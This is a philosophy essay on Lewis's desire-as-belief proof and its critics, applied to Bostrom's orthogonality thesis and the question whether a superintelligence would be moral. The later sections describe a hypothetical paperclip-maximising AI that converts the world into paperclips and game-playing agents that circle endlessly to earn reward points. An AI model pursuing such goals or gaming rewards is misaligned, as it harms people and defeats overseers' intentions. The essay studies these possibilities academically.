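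All this depends on holding the value of the tautology, V(T), fixed at zero. Jeffrey later considered letting it vary. V(T) can then rise from 0 to 4 when you learn that Meane got the job, because the world has turned out better than you expected. V(A) stays at 4, and both Invariance and Broome's original equation hold. Expected goodness naturally behaves this way, so Broome has a good reason to reject fixing V(T) at zero. Bradley and Stefánsson recognise this option but prefer the standard reading.

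Giving up Invariance while keeping V(T) fixed is not enough to save the desire-as-belief thesis. Suppose you learn that Meane got the job and that this is good. Your credence in Å is then 1, so the thesis requires V(A) to be 1. If you had instead learned that Meane got the job and that this is not good, the thesis would require V(A) to be 0. In both cases you are certain of A, so V(A) must equal V(T), which cannot be both 1 and 0 if it is fixed. A defender who keeps V(T) fixed must therefore also let the content of Å shift or limit what an agent can learn. Bradley and Stefánsson let the contents shift in their many-level version.

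They think the two-level version is false anyway. Their case of Ann and Bob, the friends who fall overboard, does not rely on Invariance. A defender might reply that a rational person would want both to survive only slightly more than Ann alone, not twice as much. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann and 95 per cent sure that it would be good to save both. The thesis then implies desires of 0.9 and 0.95. If losing both has a value of 0 and you could save Ann for certain, you should turn down any gamble on saving both that carries more than about a 5 per cent risk of losing both. Some people may be that cautious, but it is hard to believe that rationality requires it. The case also counts against Byrne and Hájek's causal thesis and Hájek and Pettit's indexical one, because both have only two levels.

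Lewis's argument for Invariance relies on maximally specific cases. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such a case would have to settle even whether it is good that the case itself obtains. But an anti-Humean can believe that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without accepting that there are further facts about whether it would be good for that to be good.

Bradley and List avoid these higher-order claims by splitting each world into a factual part, which contains all the physical facts, and an evaluative part, which contains the facts about what is good. Only factual propositions have a matching Å, and Å is normally about the evaluative part alone. Suppose an agent's credence in each world is her credence in its factual part multiplied by her credence in its evaluative part. Then A and Å are independent, and they remain so whatever purely factual news she receives. Desire-as-belief and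 Invariance can then both hold for factual propositions. This result does not cover the news "A or Å", because that news mixes fact and value.

Bradley and List think Invariance loses its appeal when facts and values are correlated. They imagine an athlete who is poor at the 100 metres and good at the high jump. She prefers worlds in which athletic ability depends more on jumping than on sprinting. If she learned that she would sprint well, she might prefer worlds in which it depends more on sprinting. Her valuation of whole worlds would then change with her beliefs about her performance, a change that Lewis's argument for Invariance rules out. They conclude that Lewis's argument is "valid only in cases in which it is unsound".

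Bradley and List's solution requires that no factual discovery change your mind about what is good. This is implausible for Meane's appointment, since a favourable referee's report should make you more confident that the appointment would be good. Bradley and List suggest that the least objectionable version of the thesis covers only complete factual descriptions of the world. The requirement is more plausible there, because learning which facts hold need not change your view of how good a given set of facts would be. But to work out how much to want Meane appointed, you would then have to average over all the complete descriptions in which Meane gets the job. That average is the expected goodness of the world given that Meane is appointed, so this version leads back to Broome's thesis.

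### Free learning

Williams would resist the proof's assumption that an agent can learn any proposition and nothing else. He doubts that we can receive pure information about a factual matter such as A without changing any of our views about what is good. If rationality requires that beliefs about the good motivate us, then perhaps no rational person could learn "A or Å" and nothing else.

He also reports that Andrew McGonigal suggested allowing the update but reinterpreting its result. After the update, you may still call the same proposition "good", but you no longer apply the same concept to it, because having the full concept requires being motivated. You are still rational, but you do not have the kind of belief that the thesis is about.

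In *Jeffrey Conditionalization, the Principal Principle, the Desire as Belief Thesis, and Adams's Thesis* (2013), Nissan-Rozen argues that Lewis's reason for rejecting desire-as-belief also applies to Lewis's own Principal Principle. That principle requires, roughly, that a person's credence in an event match what she takes its chance to be. Nissan-Rozen shows that an agent who obeys the principle can violate it after a Jeffrey conditionalization. If Lewis protects the principle by ruling out some learning experiences, the anti-Humean can defend desire-as-belief in the same way. This argument affects Lewis's 1988 proof more directly than his 1996 proof, which uses ordinary conditionalization.

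Plausibly, nobody ever learns just "A or Å", since a colleague who said something so peculiar would reveal much else. But the anti-Humean also has to exclude all other evidence that would make the equation false, including ordinary factual news such as Frederic's discovery that Stanley is not an orphan. Williams admits that a defender still has to explain how people should update on such news, if not by simply conditionalizing on it.

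### Campbell's objection

Campbell argues that the four-case table misrepresents Å, and does not challenge Invariance. Let H be the proposition that a good state of affairs obtains. It is trivially true that H would be good and trivially false that not-H would be, so by the desire-as-belief thesis V(H) = 1 and V(not-H) = 0. Jeffrey's formula then makes the value of the tautology equal to P(H). Conditionalizing on A gives V(A) = P(H | A). By the thesis, V(A) also equals P(Å), so P(Å) = P(H | A). Since credence in Å is therefore already conditional on A, conditionalizing on A again cannot change it, and A and Å are always independent. Campbell concludes that Lewis begged the question by treating them as separate propositions whose independence new evidence could destroy.

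Campbell grants that Lewis could answer by appealing to his own results about conditionals, but replies that this would be a different argument from the one Lewis gave, and that those results are controversial.

The reply does little to support the thesis. Lewis can grant that desire-as-belief implies P(Å) = P(H | A) and point out that no fixed proposition Å could satisfy that equation, as the referee's report example showed. An anti-Humean who accepts Campbell's derivation must therefore let the proposition Å vary, as Hájek and Pettit do, or drop Å and adopt the two-level form of Broome's equation, V(A) = P(H | A).

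## What does the exchange show about motivation and the orthogonality thesis?

Most of Lewis's critics take the desire-as-belief thesis to be anti-Humean and ask whether his proof refutes it. Bradley and Stefánsson also doubt that the thesis is anti-Humean, because an anti-Humean might mean any of three claims.

### Three claims about belief and desire

- Identity: some beliefs about what is good are themselves desires.
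- Necessity: nobody can hold such a belief without a matching desire.
- Rationality: a rational person's desires match such beliefs, though other people's may not.

Lewis's anti-Humean holds the identity claim or, more cautiously, the necessity claim. According to Hájek and Pettit, Lewis thought the two were equivalent. But his equation is about rational agents, so Bradley and Stefánsson read it as a version of the rationality claim. If the equation described people in general, it could be refuted without decision theory, because a depressed man can believe that it would be good to see his friends and still not want to.

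A Humean can accept the rationality claim. Bradley and Stefánsson quote Michael Smith, a prominent defender of the Humean theory, as writing that Humeans need not deny that "the contingent coexistence of certain beliefs and desires is rationally required". Suppose you believe that Meane's appointment would be good but do not want it. Smith can call you irrational and still hold that your belief will not move you to vote for Meane unless you also have the desire. The desire-as-belief thesis could therefore be true even if the Humean theory is right. If the thesis is false, an anti-Humean may still think that belief and desire are connected in some less exact way.

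Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, still agrees with Hume that what moves people to act is always a desire paired with a separate belief about how to satisfy it. But he disagrees with Hume about what reason demands, because he holds that every reflective agent is subject to moral requirements. He once defended a similar view by arguing that a desire is beyond rational criticism only if everyone whose beliefs and desires are beyond such criticism would share it. He now calls that approach a dead end and argues from the nature of agency instead.

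Lewis has a partial defence against Bradley and Stefánsson. Piller explains in *Doing What Is Best* that Lewis thinks a state counts as a belief or a desire partly because of how it fits rationally with a person's other states. If so, a theory of how rational people are moved is also a theory of what beliefs and desires are, and the rationality claim is closer to the necessity claim than it looks.

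But Piller also thinks that Humeans need some claim of this kind. If you believe that your reasons favour an option but feel no inclination to take it, you are not fully rational, whatever your theory of reasons. Bradley and Stefánsson give a similar example. They let Å mean "A would satisfy my considered desires", which doesn't mention objective goodness. Many people who think value depends on desire would say that a rational person wants A to the degree that she believes Å. Lewis's proof works equally well against this claim, because it doesn't depend on what Å means.

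Oddie worries that Lewis's proof threatens realism about value. As Bradley and Stefánsson report his argument, an ideal agent's desires would be in harmony with her ethical beliefs, so she would want whatever she believes to be good. If Lewis is right, nobody can be both harmonious in this way and fully rational. Ordinary speech gives the ideal of harmony some support. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Value, Reality and Desire* discusses a contrast that Oddie finds puzzling: "it is good, but he has no desire for it" sounds ordinary, while "it is good, but I have no desire for it" sounds odd.

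Bradley and Stefánsson answer that the choice between harmony and rationality is just as awkward for people who think value depends on desire as for people who think it doesn't. Broome's thesis lets both groups avoid the choice. If an agent satisfies his equation with a ranking of worlds that she believes to be correct, the strength of her desire for Meane to be appointed equals the good she expects if Meane is appointed. Her desires therefore agree with her judgements about value. Lewis's proof rules out harmony only for someone who insists that each desire must match a single credence.

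### Bostrom's thesis and the Humean theory

The difference between what moves an agent and what reason requires of it also matters in a debate about artificial intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which says that levels of intelligence and final goals can be paired in more or less any combination. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

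The words "more or less" in the orthogonality thesis allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, so it does not imply that engineers could easily give a highly intelligent system any goal they chose.

Bostrom compares the orthogonality thesis with the Humean theory of motivation because the theory would block the objection that enough intelligence brings certain beliefs, such as beliefs about what is good, and that these beliefs necessarily produce certain motives. Humeans deny the second claim. In a footnote, Bostrom lists Lewis's 1988 article among recent defences of the theory, alongside work by Smith and Neil Sinhababu.

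Lewis's article gives Bostrom's orthogonality thesis limited support, because it does not refute Desire by Necessity, the view that all rational agents desire the good. If that view were true and high intelligence guaranteed the relevant kind of rationality, this would threaten the thesis. Smith's Humeanism leaves the same possibility open, since a fully rational agent would have whatever desires reason requires. Sinhababu defends a stronger theory, on which reasoning can change a desire only if its premises include another desire. This supports Bostrom more directly, because an agent could not reason from factual or moral beliefs alone to a new desire.

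Bostrom describes three ways orthogonality could hold even if beliefs can motivate by themselves, so his case does not depend on any of these theories.

1. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs motivate it to do.
2. High intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs.
3. Someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, and give it any final goal.

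The reply about standing desires works if beliefs about the good supply only some of an agent's motivation. It fails against an anti-Humean who says that these beliefs fix the strength of all the agent's desires, because no independent desire would remain to override them. The desire-as-belief thesis and an anti-Humean reading of Broome's equation both imply this about any agent they cover. To answer this anti-Humean, Bostrom must say that some intelligent agents lack the beliefs or fall outside the theory. The alien system would fall outside it, since Lewis and Broome both describe agents by their credences and desirabilities.

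Bostrom has another reply, which relies on his definition of intelligence. He uses the word to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means to ends, not everything that philosophers call rationality. He illustrates the difference with Derek Parfit's example of a hedonist who cares about all his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be superb at planning for what he wants.

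Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, avoids theories of moral motivation. He defends a narrower thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided the goal is not unmanageably complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. He says that anyone who denies this must name a goal that no efficient real-world algorithm could have, and must also believe that a human society determined to build such an algorithm would fail even with a million years and enormous resources. His point is strongest for designs that store the goal separately from the planning machinery, since one could replace the goal without changing the planning. He accepts that many systems, including neural networks and human beings, lack this design, and he offers other arguments for them.

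### Would moral truths motivate any mind that grasped them?

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Dung sets out an objection that Olle Häggström developed in 2018. If there are objective moral truths and they can be known, a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, would know them. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines moral internalism as the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily comes with at least some motivation to act on it. If this view is also true, it seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

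Many specialists accept at least one of these premises. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Internalism was favoured by 41 per cent, and 45 per cent favoured externalism, which denies the necessary link between moral judgement and motivation. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so fewer people hold the combination than one might expect from the separate figures.

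Dung replies that many internalists accept only a conditional version of internalism, on which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither. Dung also replies that many internalists think other motives can outweigh the moral one, which allows for the overriding desires Bostrom describes.

His other reply grants internalism in its strongest form. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers on what people ought to do and feel no inclination to do any of it. Strong internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say that she is not making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she lacks the concepts or uses "ought" only to report what others call obligatory. They would have to say the same of a machine that announced "killing is wrong" and then turned everyone into paperclips. As Dung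 remarks, "This is not comforting". If internalism is true, we would describe the machine's state of mind differently, but we would have no reason to expect the machine to behave differently.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *the domain of orthogonality*, tries to close this gap. It argues that a machine would have to predict how people would resist in order to turn the world into paperclips. Because human behaviour depends on morality, the machine would have to understand morality to make those predictions, and if moral truths motivate whoever understands them, the machine would give up its plan. The post concedes that knowledge of moral truths might not motivate if it is merely implicit, and that a sufficiently powerful machine might not need to predict anyone. A simpler difficulty is that predicting people requires knowing what they believe to be good, but not sharing those beliefs. A historian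 can predict how a village that feared witches would treat a suspect without believing in witches.

*Against Coercion* (2026) makes a recent version of the objection, arguing that if moral realism is true, an AI that is a genuine moral agent will adopt objective values whether or not its designers want it to. The argument depends mostly on the condition "genuine moral agent", which an intelligent system might not meet. The paper also says that moral agents can break moral rules, and that they deserve blame only because they can. This makes it hard to see why moral agency would guarantee good behaviour.

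Müller and Cannon have objected that "intelligence" is ambiguous in the argument that AI threatens human survival. Häggström (2021) defends the argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. As Dung presents Müller and Cannon's case, a machine that surpassed humans at all kinds of thinking could ask whether its goals were sensible, as humans can. Dung answers that being able to reconsider a goal does not give a machine a motive to change it. A machine that wants only paperclips will foresee that adopting another goal would lead to fewer paperclips.

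Dung also finds some evidence for orthogonality in reinforcement learning, in which developers train a system to maximise a numerical reward. They can train capable systems on very different rewards, including pointless ones. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles endlessly because this earns points. Dung leaves open whether developers could use any reward at all to train the much wider abilities of a superintelligence.

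### Two agents who satisfy Broome's equation

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are entirely separate, and says that classical decision theory makes the same assumption. This is partly true of Jeffrey's theory, which takes an agent's ranking of whole worlds as given. Broome's equation doesn't restrict that ranking either.

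Suppose a city has one load of steel, which will go to either a half-built hospital or a paperclip factory. Hana and Pavel agree about every ordinary fact, including what is likely to happen in each case. Hana cares only about the hospital and Pavel only about paperclips.

| Kind of world | Credence if the hospital gets the steel | Credence if the factory gets it | Hana's ranking | Pavel's ranking |
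|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital opens | 0.8 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| The factory makes a million extra paperclips | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Hana's desire for the hospital to get the steel has degree 0.8 × 10 = 8, and her desire for the factory to get it has degree 0. Pavel's desires have degree 0 for the hospital and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the factory. If each agent's own desires determine how good the worlds are, both agents satisfy Broome's equation.

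More information about hospitals and factories will not make Hana and Pavel want the same thing. If they learn that the hospital is short of nurses, and their credence that it will open with the steel drops to 0.3, Hana's desire falls to 3 and Pavel's stays the same. Greater intelligence would give both more accurate credences and better plans, so Pavel would become better at getting paperclips.

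An anti-Humean who wants to exclude Pavel must first deny that his desires settle how good the worlds are. But even if Hana's ranking is objectively right, this does not exclude Pavel, because Broome's equation uses an agent's credences about goodness, and Pavel may be certain that worlds full of paperclips are good to degree 10. The equation then gives him the same desires as before. He is wrong about the good, but he desires each outcome exactly to the degree that he expects it to be good.

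So the anti-Humean must add that intelligence would correct Pavel's beliefs about the good. If it did, the equation would determine how his desires should change. Once he is 75 per cent confident that Hana's ranking is right and 25 per cent confident in his old one, his desire that the hospital get the steel should have degree 0.75 × 8 = 6, and his desire that the factory get it should have degree 0.25 × 9 = 2.25. He should start to prefer that the hospital get it when his confidence in her ranking passes about 53 per cent. These results assume that both rankings use the same scale and that Pavel's doubts about value are independent of his beliefs about the steel. But Bostrom's second reply was that intelligence might not bring such beliefs, and neither Lewis nor Broome argues that it would.

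Even correct beliefs would not be enough unless Pavel's desires followed them. He might become certain that Hana is right and still want paperclips as much as before. He would then violate Broome's equation on its objective reading, and the anti-Humean could call him irrational. Bostrom could agree, since Pavel, like Parfit's hedonist, might still be excellent at predicting and planning. To show that Pavel is impossible, the anti-Humean would have to show that nobody can plan that well without wanting what they believe to be good.
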